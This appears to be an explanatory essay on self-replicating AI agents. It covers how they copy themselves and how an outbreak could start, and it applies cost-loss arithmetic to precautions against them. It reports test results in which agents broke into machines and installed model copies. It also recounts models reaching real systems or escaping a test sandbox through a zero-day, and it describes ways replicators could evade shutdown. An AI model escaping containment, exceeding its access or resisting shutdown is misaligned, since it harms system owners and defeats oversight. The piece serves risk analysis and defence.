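# Weighing cheap precautions against self-replicating AI agents when the risk is hard to estimate

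## What are replicating AI agents, and what has to be decided about them?

A replicating AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose its actions and can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. AI-safety researchers have long discussed this possibility as *autonomous replication and adaptation*, and in 2026 researchers got agents to copy themselves across contained test networks. Safety researchers worry about an outbreak, in which a population of such agents keeps growing, or persists, outside human control.

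Nobody can say with confidence how likely an outbreak of replicating AI agents is, but some of the measures that might prevent one look cheap. Some companies and governments therefore have to decide whether to pay for these measures despite the uncertainty.

### What an agent consists of

Current AI agents are built around a language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces. Running the model is called *inference*, and anyone with the weights and a computer with enough memory can do it. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An inference provider is a company that runs a model, either its own or an open-weight one, and answers requests to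 it over the internet.

An AI model by itself only answers prompts. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a *scaffold* or *harness*, that sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action specified in its answer (such as a command, web request or file transfer), sends back the result, and repeats the process. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm built this way. The worm's software has a core that processes observations, a memory that keeps discoveries from one model call to the next, and tools for working on other machines. Many agents also have a few text files containing standing instructions, a description of their character and notes on past work. All of this has to run on a server, and somebody has to pay for the server and for running the model.

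An agent can replicate without copying most of this. The new machine can download an open-source scaffold or the weights of an open-weight model from a public repository. The instruction and memory files must be copied, because they make one agent different from another. Servers and money can't be copied, so each new agent needs its own supply. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, therefore covers more than copying. It divides replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights (getting them out of the owner's systems), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods.

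### Weight replicators and scaffold replicators

A *weight replicator* carries or downloads its own model weights and runs them on the machines it reaches. A *scaffold replicator* copies only its small instruction and memory files and calls a model that someone else runs. The fullest account of scaffold replicators is *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) by eggsyntax, a writer on AI-safety forums. It starts from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular early that year.

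The essay gives a harmless example of how an agent copies itself. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent, calls it BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a commercial hosting provider. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads the OpenClaw software onto it from the public repository, copies its own personality files across and starts a second BobClaw. In the worrying versions, the main difference is that no human controls the copy, or that the copy is running scams.

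The files that make a particular OpenClaw agent unique come to about 50 kilobytes. Even if history and to-do lists increase that to a megabyte, a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can upload it in about a second. A model with 500 billion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte and would take a little more than nine days to upload over the same connection. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) experimented with a smaller model of 9 billion parameters, which at two bytes each takes up 18 gigabytes and would upload in about four hours. Small models are also less capable, however, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that Anthropic did not show a small model replicating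 by itself across consumer hardware.

A scaffold replicator carries so little that it depends on other people's services, and eggsyntax describes several ways to cut it off. The hosting provider can shut down the server, though this works less well if the agent hides on the dark web or runs on a distributed system without a single operator. Inference providers can refuse its calls, but it can switch to another model or disguise what the calls are for. Its payments can be stopped easily if it uses a credit card, but shutting down a cryptocurrency token may not be easy. Someone might also find a security flaw in the agent software and use it to disable the copies. All of these require someone to notice the agent first, and one that does nothing flagrant looks like any other web application that calls a language model. eggsyntax concludes that shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult,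 with the most difficult case being an agent that uses an open-weight model on distributed hosting.

A weight replicator must obtain a model's weights and rent or capture machines with enough memory and processing power to run them, but it doesn't depend on an inference provider. It can download the weights of an open-weight model, but to get a company's secret model it must steal a very large file from a firm that is trying to prevent the theft. Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator spread over household devices would have no central point where anyone could switch it off.

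eggsyntax considers the potential harm from weight replicators much more severe than that from scaffold replicators. eggsyntax expects scaffold replicators to cause the same harms as computer viruses (cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam, stolen computing time), but argues that a model able to replicate its own weights would be advanced enough for an AI takeover to be a real risk. A later result weakens that argument. The essay appeared in March 2026, and by June Guan and colleagues had a weight replicator working in a contained network, using an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Nobody would expect that model to be capable of a takeover. The distinction is therefore a good guide to who could stop an agent, but not to how much damage it could do.

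The line between weight replicators and scaffold replicators is not sharp. Guan and colleagues' worm installed a full copy of the model on captured machines with a GPU. On small devices it installed only the software, which sent its queries to the captured GPU machines. The worm still counts as a weight replicator, since no outside company ran the model for it. Anthropic's researchers also describe an "API-based replicator", which gets its inference by stealing people's credentials for commercial AI services, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. That makes it a scaffold replicator. In replies to readers, eggsyntax expects the two kinds to mostly merge as models improve, because an agent that can run its own model is harder to shut down.

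### How an AI worm differs from an ordinary worm

An *AI worm* is a replicating agent that, unlike BobClaw, spreads by breaking into machines. Its predecessor, the ordinary computer worm, also spreads between machines by making copies of itself, and nobody has to direct it. One such worm, WannaCry, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

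Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods that their makers chose in advance, and they stop spreading once owners patch the flaws those methods exploit. An AI worm examines each target, devises an attack, and revises it if it fails. The worm of Guan and colleagues even read security advisories to exploit vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended. Patching one flaw therefore still leaves an AI worm other ways in. It also runs on the machines it captures, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can refuse it service.

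Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, is less impressed by the novelty. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he recalls Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common direction) that knocked large parts of the American internet offline in 2016. Mirai already ran on household routers and cameras with different chips, but a person had to adapt the malware to each new type. AI might automate that work. He thinks this changes the economics of attack and defence but doesn't produce new kinds of attack. He also considers "self-replicating" something of a misnomer for what Anthropic tested, since the researchers split models across several devices. He expects a real AI botnet to put a small coordination tool on each device, not a whole copy of itself.

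He has a point about the word, but it makes little difference to someone deciding on precautions. A network that shares one model among many captured devices, and adds devices without human help, is still growing and has no owner who can turn it off. His advice that patching, isolation and decent passwords remain the right response matters more. Those measures work against agents that break in, but not against one that rents its servers with a valid card. Know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is before a service is sold, have a similar limit because a worm that spreads by breaking in never becomes a customer.

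### How an outbreak could start

Most obviously, someone could start an outbreak by releasing the agents deliberately. A criminal might want the income, and some people like the idea. eggsyntax cites a project named Automaton, whose creator wants to build self-replicating agents and release them, and mentions that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried to explain why this was unwise. When a person intends the outbreak, it requires only *capability* (what a system can do when told to), and the system's *propensity* (what it tends to do unprompted) hardly matters.

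An outbreak could also start by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and put the number of incidents at four, all in tests from the same partner. These were break-ins, but laboratories also test for replication, and a replication test with the same faulty set-up could accidentally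 release an agent.

The last way replication can start is that an agent copies itself without being asked, perhaps because a second copy helps with some other task. This requires a propensity to replicate as well as the capability. A July 2026 case at OpenAI comes closer to this than Anthropic's does. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and, Axios reports, exploited a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw with no fix yet) to get internet access. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, was testing without the safeguards it puts on its public products, so the episode is weaker evidence of how those products behave in ordinary use.

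Real cases may well mix these origins. eggsyntax expects that people could help an agent at any stage, for money, out of ideology, or because it persuaded them. The starting point also matters less once copies are spreading, because every change to an agent's text files works like a mutation, and the versions that spread best become the most common. Over time, even if the outbreak began as a prank, the population is likely to get better at spreading and more inclined to do it.

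An agent's origin affects which precautions can help. Stricter isolation of test environments guards against laboratory accidents and against agents that break out on their own initiative during a test, but not against a hobbyist with an open-weight model.

### The decision

No single body decides about replicating agents. The choice falls separately to several kinds of organisation, each of which controls something that at least some of these agents need:

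- Hosting providers, which rent out servers, could watch for machines that make frequent calls to inference providers and look more closely at the suspicious ones.
- Inference providers could learn to recognise calls from replicating agents and prepare to block them.
- Payment firms could work out when an account that an agent operates should trigger stricter identity checks.
- Device makers could ship products with fewer holes.
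- Governments could require any of this, as the United Kingdom already does in banning easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices.

Each of them has roughly the same three options. It can pay a modest sum now for a precaution, pay for more evidence first, or wait, which costs nothing today. For evidence, eggsyntax suggests testing whether an agent can open and fund a hosting account, keep itself running there for a week, and go on to make further copies, and how often it does such things unprompted. One reader of the essay defended waiting, arguing that defences should be weak at the outset so that a clumsy early outbreak would alarm the public. Another objected that a warning loses its value if people could have prevented the event and chose not to. The options can also be combined. For example, a hosting provider can write a response plan this month and commission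 tests for next month.

The best option depends on how likely an outbreak is during the period in question if nobody takes the precaution, how much harm an outbreak would do, and the drawbacks of the precaution itself. The provider has to spend money on staff and software, and it will also block some customers by mistake. Many agents do legitimate work for a responsible owner, and eggsyntax warns that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very hard.

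The precaution's effectiveness, the share of the expected harm it removes, matters as much. It could even be negative, meaning the precaution adds to the harm. A commenter on the essay compared this to antibiotic resistance, because a measure that eliminates only some of the replicators leaves the hardiest to multiply. eggsyntax agreed for a population that is already evolving, but thought it less of a concern while there are few replicators and little mutation.

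Finally, a precaution is easier to reverse than an outbreak. A hosting provider can drop a monitoring rule that turns out to be pointless. An outbreak may be possible to suppress while it is small but, in eggsyntax's judgement, much harder or even impossible to suppress once the agents have begun to evolve. Even ordinary malware can be hard to suppress. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind a program called Emotet and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

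## Why does a low probability not settle whether to act?

A low probability of an outbreak doesn't settle whether to prepare for one, because the decision also depends on three other numbers: the yearly cost of the precaution (C), the loss that an outbreak would cause (L), and the fraction of the expected loss that the precaution removes (r). *Expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of an outbreak in a given year when nobody takes the precaution, the expected loss for that year is p × L. An unlikely event can therefore have a larger expected loss than a likely one if it does enough damage.

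### From a table of losses to a rule

Take a decision-maker who can either buy a measure or do without it, in a year that either would or would not have brought an outbreak. There are four possible losses:

| | No outbreak was coming | An outbreak was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Does not buy the measure | 0 | L |
| Buys the measure | C | C + (1 − r) × L |

The buyer pays C in both columns. If an outbreak was coming, the measure removes a fraction r of the loss on average, leaving (1 − r) × L. A measure with r = 30% might prevent three outbreaks in ten entirely and have no effect on the rest, or prevent none and reduce the damage from each by 30%.

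Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is C + p × (1 − r) × L, because the cost is certain and the remaining damage is not. Buying is the better choice when

C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − r) × L from both sides leaves

C < p × r × L

So a measure is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to avert. Dividing both sides by r × L turns this into a condition on the probability:

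p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. Above it the measure is worth its cost, and below it the money is better kept.

C has to include every drawback of the measure, not only the money spent on it. The rule also compares the measure only with doing nothing, so a measure can pass and still be a poor use of money if the same sum would prevent more harm elsewhere.

### An invented example

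Suppose that hosting providers could spend $50 million a year monitoring their servers for replicating agents, that an outbreak would do $20 billion of damage, and that the monitoring would cut the expected loss by 30%. These figures are invented to show how the rule behaves.

For every outbreak that would otherwise happen, the monitoring saves an average of 30% of $20 billion, or $6 billion. The monitoring costs $50 million a year, so it breaks even when the annual probability of an outbreak is $50 million divided by $6 billion, which is 0.83%, or one outbreak in 120 years. A provider that puts the probability at 1% should pay for the monitoring, even though it is 99% confident that the year would have had no outbreak anyway, because it spends $50 million to avert an expected $60 million in losses.

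The answer depends heavily on the other inputs. Changing them in the invented example gives these thresholds:

| Invented case | C | L | r | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $50 million | $20 billion | 30% | 0.83% |
| Weaker measure | $50 million | $20 billion | 3% | 8.3% |
| Smaller harm | $50 million | $1 billion | 30% | 16.7% |
| Weaker measure and smaller harm | $50 million | $1 billion | 3% | 167% |

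A measure that is a tenth as effective needs an outbreak to be ten times as likely to be worth its cost. In the last row, the break-even probability is above 100%, so the measure would be a waste of money even if an outbreak were certain. A high probability of an outbreak therefore does not justify a precaution by itself, because the precaution must also be effective enough to be worth its cost.

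By the same arithmetic, a precaution may not be worth buying even when the harm is likely. A 50% chance each year of a $50 million loss is an expected loss of $25 million a year. The same $50 million measure, which again removes 30% of the expected loss, would avert $7.5 million a year, too little to justify its price. A $20 billion outbreak with a 1% chance of happening is fifty times less likely, but its expected loss is $200 million, eight times as much.

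r is the share of the expected loss that a measure prevents, which can differ from the share of outbreaks it stops. Outbreaks vary in size, and a measure may work only against the less sophisticated ones. Suppose nine outbreaks in ten would cost $1 billion each and the tenth $191 billion, so the average is still $20 billion. A measure that prevented all the small outbreaks and none of the large ones would stop 90% of outbreaks but reduce the average loss by only $0.9 billion, so r would be 4.5%. The break-even probability would then be 5.6% a year instead of 0.83%.

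The break-even probability also rises with each added measure. If the first measure has removed 30% of the expected loss, a second with the same price and the same proportional effect removes 30% of the remaining 70%, or 21% of the original loss. Its break-even probability is therefore 1.19%, and that of a third such measure is 1.7%. Several precautions that each look worthwhile alone may not all be worth buying together.

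### Where the rule comes from

Meteorologists call this rule the *cost-loss model*, which J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier set out in a 1955 article on the economic value of weather forecasts. A fruit grower, for example, can pay C to protect a crop against frost or risk losing L. In the simplest version the protection works completely, so r is 1 and the grower should protect the crop whenever the probability of frost exceeds C / L. It can therefore be sensible for a grower with cheap heaters and a valuable crop to light them at a 5% chance of frost, and for a neighbour with expensive heaters and a poor crop to leave them off at 40%.

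Allan Murphy used the model in 1977 to compare different kinds of forecast. A forecaster who announces only "frost" or "no frost" in effect picks one threshold for all growers, though their own thresholds differ. Reliable probabilities let each grower apply their own threshold, and Murphy showed that these forecasts are worth at least as much to every user as the yes-or-no kind.

Knowing that an outbreak is unlikely doesn't settle whether to act, mainly because the usefulness of that forecast depends on the organisation's break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth taking. The forecast is good enough for an organisation whose break-even probability is 50%, but almost useless to one whose break-even probability is 0.83%, since "unlikely" covers both 0.1% and 10%.

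After a few hundred nights with a 20% forecast of frost, anyone can check whether frost came on about a fifth of them. No such record exists for outbreaks of replicating agents, so no estimate of p has been tested this way.

Lawyers have a similar rule. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. Richard Posner, another American judge, applied this reasoning to asteroid impacts, bioterrorism and other disasters in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that Posner used the value of human lives to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks.

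Posner also ran the calculation backwards. Dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause gives a rough estimate of the probability the government is implicitly assuming. In the invented example, a government that refused to pay for the monitoring would be acting as if an outbreak had a probability below 0.83% a year. But this inference holds only if the government accepts the other figures. It might think an outbreak quite likely but doubt that monitoring would remove 30% of the loss.

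### One only has to judge which side of the threshold p is on

The rule doesn't require estimating the yearly probability of an outbreak to the nearest tenth of a percent, which would be hopeless at present. In the invented example, someone who estimates 2% and someone who estimates 40% disagree enormously, but both should pay for the monitoring, while someone who estimates 0.01% should not. Paying to narrow the range of estimates that a decision-maker takes seriously is worthwhile only if the range includes the break-even probability, because otherwise more precision won't change the decision.

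Even then, a decision-maker who is unsure between several probabilities can average them, weighting each by how plausible it seems. The average is enough because expected loss is proportional to p when the other inputs are fixed. Suppose a provider is 90% confident that no outbreak is possible with present technology, and 10% confident that outbreaks have a 10% chance each year. Its overall probability is 1% a year, slightly above the invented threshold, so it could be fairly sure that there is nothing to worry about and still have reason to pay for the precaution.

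This assumes the weights are meaningful. People who think no single probability is defensible need other decision rules. But in many disagreements about p, the parties don't reach that question because they haven't worked out whether their disagreement affects the choice.

Another common approach is to focus on cost. Fist, Khan and colleagues do this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a proposal about a different risk, the automation of AI research. They want policies to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if that risk turns out to be unlikely, and to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. Choosing such measures limits how much money a mistake can waste, but deciding whether to buy one still requires a value for r. If a $50 million measure has no effect on outbreaks and no side benefits, it wastes $50 million at any value of p.

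### What risk aversion adds

Most people are *risk-averse*. They would pay more than $100 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $10,000, because losing $10,000 hurts more than a hundred times as much as losing $100. This is why people buy insurance even though insurers profit from it. The reasoning so far has left out risk aversion, because it has counted every lost dollar the same, whoever loses it and however much they have left.

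Economists represent the effect with a *utility function*, a curve that shows how much money is worth to its owner and flattens as the owner gets richer. A common choice is utility = −1/c, where c is the amount the owner has to spend. Under this function, a loss of L to someone with wealth W matters as much as a loss of L × W / (W − L) would if every dollar counted equally. The factor W / (W − L) is close to 1 when L is a small part of W and becomes very large as L approaches W.

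In the invented example, suppose the whole $20 billion loss falls on one company worth $25 billion, and the measure works by making an outbreak less likely. The factor is 25 / 5, or 5, so the loss counts as $100 billion. The break-even probability falls from 0.83% to about 0.17% a year. If a national economy of $20 trillion absorbed the same loss evenly, the factor would be 1.001 and risk aversion would make almost no difference.

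Risk aversion strengthens the case for precautions mainly when the harm is large relative to the resources of whoever bears it. An outbreak that emptied a few thousand people's savings could matter more than its dollar total suggests, even in a very rich country. Risk aversion can also weaken the case slightly, because a precaution that only lowers the probability of harm can fail, leaving the buyer with the full loss plus the cost of the precaution. This hardly matters when a $25 billion company buys a $50 million measure, but it would matter for an expensive precaution.

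### Jones's estimate of what to spend on existential risk

The rule gives a yes or no for a measure with a fixed price. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much a country should spend in total to reduce the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone. He writes that the question first seemed too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic changed his mind. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, the country's yearly output, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He admits that the analogy has many limits and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

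Jones's calculation uses the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use figures of around $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US output per person of about $85,000. If the risk is ten to twenty years away and people spread the payment over that time, Jones puts the appropriate spending at 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

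In the expected-loss rule, this case has p = 1%, L = $10 million per person and r = 1. In the rest of the paper, Jones tries to replace r = 1 with a more believable assumption.

He imagines one typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, with c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best x is the amount at which the last dollar spent on safety adds exactly as much as it would have added to consumption. Writing s for the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges this condition into

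s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the discounted value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Average consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth roughly 180 years of it. With η at 0.01, a value that Jones calls plausible, and δ at 1%, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. The person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

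For a fuller answer Jones has to say how the risk responds to spending. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the part of it that money can remove at all. The removable part then shrinks exponentially, so each further slice of spending takes the same fraction of whatever is left. This is the same pattern of diminishing returns as with the second and third measures in the invented example. Jones sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on the problem, and calls that fraction ξ.

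His baseline has a 1% risk that arrives once, after ten years. Half of it is removable, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The utility curve is the −1/c curve used above, apart from a constant. He gives no weight to future generations. Solving the model numerically, he gets an optimal spending share of 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

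| Jones's assumption | Optimal spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
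| The risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56% |

In one of these rows, more effective spending lowers the optimal amount from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller sum is enough to remove most of the risk that can be removed.

Jones also works out when the right amount is zero. Let WTP stand for what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. A life that has thirty years left when the risk arrives is worth about 120 years of income after discounting. Multiplying by the 1% risk and the removable half gives a WTP of 0.6. Spending nothing is optimal when, approximately,

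ξ × T × WTP < 1

where T is the number of years before the risk arrives. The left side is the harm that the first dollar of spending averts, in dollars. This is the same comparison as p × r × L against C, applied to one dollar at a time. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar averts three dollars of expected harm. Because the figure is proportional to the risk, the approximate break-even risk in Jones's baseline is a third of 1% over the decade. At 0.1%, one of his own examples, the best amount to spend is nothing. It is also nothing if the risk stays at 1% but the money works only a fifth as well.

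Jones doesn't claim to know any of these inputs, so he also drew them at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the part that spending could remove anywhere from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the draws and zero in 33.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and optimal spending was zero in 12.8% of the draws.

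Each draw gives the best amount for someone who knows the inputs, but a real government has to choose one amount without knowing which draw matches reality. At roughly average values of the inputs, the first dollar still averts more than a dollar of expected harm, so that one amount is above zero. The 33.1% is therefore not a one-in-three case for doing nothing. The 8.1% average isn't the amount such a government should spend either, because it averages the best amounts from 10 million draws, each of which treats the inputs as known.

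The inputs to Jones's result are not equally well supported. The value of a life has the best support, since agencies use it every day. The 1% risk is a judgement, and it is lower than many researchers' estimates. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The effectiveness of spending is close to a pure guess, and the result depends heavily on it. In his quick calculation, a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, and optimal spending is 1.8% of income. In the baseline of the full model, the reduction works out at 0.275%, and optimal spending is 15.8% of income. Jones doesn't identify any programme that would achieve either reduction.

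A weaker conclusion about probability survives this criticism. In an article from his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), Jones says that people don't have to believe the risk is 90% to want to act, and that 1% is enough to justify economically large steps. His figures support this if the steps work reasonably well.

The conclusion also doesn't depend on caring about the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more than they do on preventing catastrophes in general, including AI disasters. *Longtermists* have argued for preventing existential catastrophes by giving great weight to the people who might live in the far future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that a democratic government can't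 adopt it as policy.

### RAND's break-even studies

In an October 2025 report for RAND, an American policy-research organisation, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger used the same kind of reasoning without first trying to fix a probability. The report is about how to value preparation for AI disasters, from industrial accidents to extinction. In what RAND describes as a cost-benefit logic, an analyst starts with the cost of a prevention, mitigation or response measure and works out which combinations of probability, harm and effectiveness would justify it. Readers can then judge whether any of those combinations is believable.

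The report also covers much smaller harms than Jones does. Jackson (2026) explains in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that he and Frelinger modeled plausible AI incidents on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest of these would fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

Jackson's later paper gives a reason to take the smaller incidents seriously. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson thinks AI agents will make these "normal" accidents frequent, and that the total harm could cancel much of the benefit from AI, or in the worst case all of it.

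A precaution that isn't worth its cost against one small loss can be worth it when such losses are frequent. In the invented example, monitoring wasn't worth its cost against a single 50% chance of a $50 million loss. Suppose instead that twenty $50 million incidents happened every year and that the same monitoring prevented 30% of the damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and spending $50 million on monitoring would prevent $300 million of it. So a decision-maker who considers only the worst imaginable outbreak may undervalue a precaution that also helps with ordinary break-ins and scams.

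A RAND study from March 2026 used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on the public-discussion site Society Speaks. Research is harder to assess than a monitoring service because nobody knows in advance whether it will produce anything that works. Its r is therefore an average over projects that succeed and projects that fail.

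In the invented example, suppose that a country spends $10 billion on such research, and that the results protect it for ten years and remove 30% of the expected loss from outbreaks. The research then costs $1 billion for each year of protection. If a $20 billion outbreak is the only harm considered, the break-even probability is 16.7% a year, twenty times the figure for the monitoring. A defender of the programme would have to believe that outbreaks are quite likely or, more plausibly, point to other benefits, such as fewer ordinary AI failures or more useful products. The study therefore had good reason to include benefits as well as risks. For the same reason, a favourable result for a broad research programme is not evidence that any particular precaution against replicating agents is worth buying.

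### From these studies to replicating agents

Neither Jones's estimate nor RAND's analyses can fill in the numbers for replicating agents, and it would be easy to borrow the wrong ones.

Jones's 1% is a probability of extinction from AI by any route, so it can't be used as the probability of an outbreak of self-replicating agents. Such agents could spread widely, run scams and cost people a lot of money without killing anyone. AI could also cause a catastrophe without any agent copying itself. The probability of an outbreak might therefore be far above or far below 1%.

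The two figures also cover different periods. Jones's 1% is a single risk that arrives at the end of a decade, while the 0.83% in the invented example applies to every year. At a constant 0.83% a year, with each year independent, the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years would be about 8%. Someone who puts the probability for the decade at, say, 3% and compares it directly with the yearly threshold will buy a measure that fails the test, because 3% is below the ten-year equivalent of 8%.

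The value of a statistical life does carry over, and it allows L to include deaths alongside stolen money and broken computers. At $10 million each, 2,000 deaths would account for the entire $20 billion in the invented example. This also makes L extremely sensitive to the worst case. The United States has about 340 million people, so losing all of them would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. If an outbreak had even a one-in-100,000 chance of ending that way, that chance alone would add $34 billion to L, more than all the other damage in the example. A decision-maker who includes that possibility will find almost any effective measure worthwhile, including some they might otherwise reject. Whether such tiny probabilities of enormous harm should drive a decision is a separate dispute.

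These studies help least with estimating effectiveness. Jones assumes a figure for what a year's GDP would achieve, and that figure covers all safety spending combined. A hosting provider needs to know how much of the expected loss its own monitoring would remove, given that an agent might move to a provider that doesn't monitor.

In Jones's model, the same person pays for safety and benefits from it, whereas a hosting provider would pay the full cost of monitoring and suffer only a small part of the damage from an outbreak. Jones says that the actions of AI laboratories have huge effects on others and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. With the invented figures, if a provider paid the whole $50 million but would bear only 1% of the $20 billion loss, its own break-even probability would be 83% a year. A precaution can therefore be well worth its cost to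 society even when the company that has to install it would clearly lose money.

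## What have tests shown that AI agents can do?

In tests, AI agents have broken into weakly protected computers, installed working copies of an AI model on them, and had those copies attack more computers without human help. Researchers built the networks for these tests and planted or left vulnerabilities in the machines. The tests have not shown a small model spreading by itself across ordinary household devices.

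The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the results measure capability. They are weak evidence of what agents would do unprompted.

### Early tests of the separate steps

In RepliBench, published in April 2025, Black and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks, in 20 groups, covering the components of self-replication. They concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

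That score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is a generous measure. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Ten attempts may be realistic for an agent that attacks one machine after another, but not for one whose hosting provider closes its account after the first mistake.

Black and colleagues also scored the tasks separately, but a replicating agent has to complete them in sequence. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time completes all eight in 43% of attempts. A model could therefore pass most of RepliBench and still be unable to replicate.

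RepliBench covered how an agent obtains money, accounts and servers, which the experiments of 2026 mostly left out. In the later experiments, the agents captured machines or found them already open, so they never had to pay for one. Those experiments are therefore good evidence about AI worms, but much weaker evidence about a scaffold replicator on a rented server.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying step. In their first study, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they told two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make working copies of themselves. Over ten trials, one model succeeded 50% of the time and the other 90%. The agents dealt with obstacles nobody had prepared them for, such as missing files and conflicting programs, and sometimes restarted the machine to clear an error. In March 2025, the Fudan team reported that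 11 of 32 AI systems replicated when told to. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

These agents already had direct access to the machine they were copying themselves to. The test therefore showed that open-weight models could install a copy of themselves, but not whether an agent could get into a machine without the owner's permission.

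### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, at the AI-safety organisation Palisade Research, tested hacking and replication together in May 2026. Each run used two containers, isolated software environments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second container, find login details there, and install a complete copy of a model and its scaffold. No human helped after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

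| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
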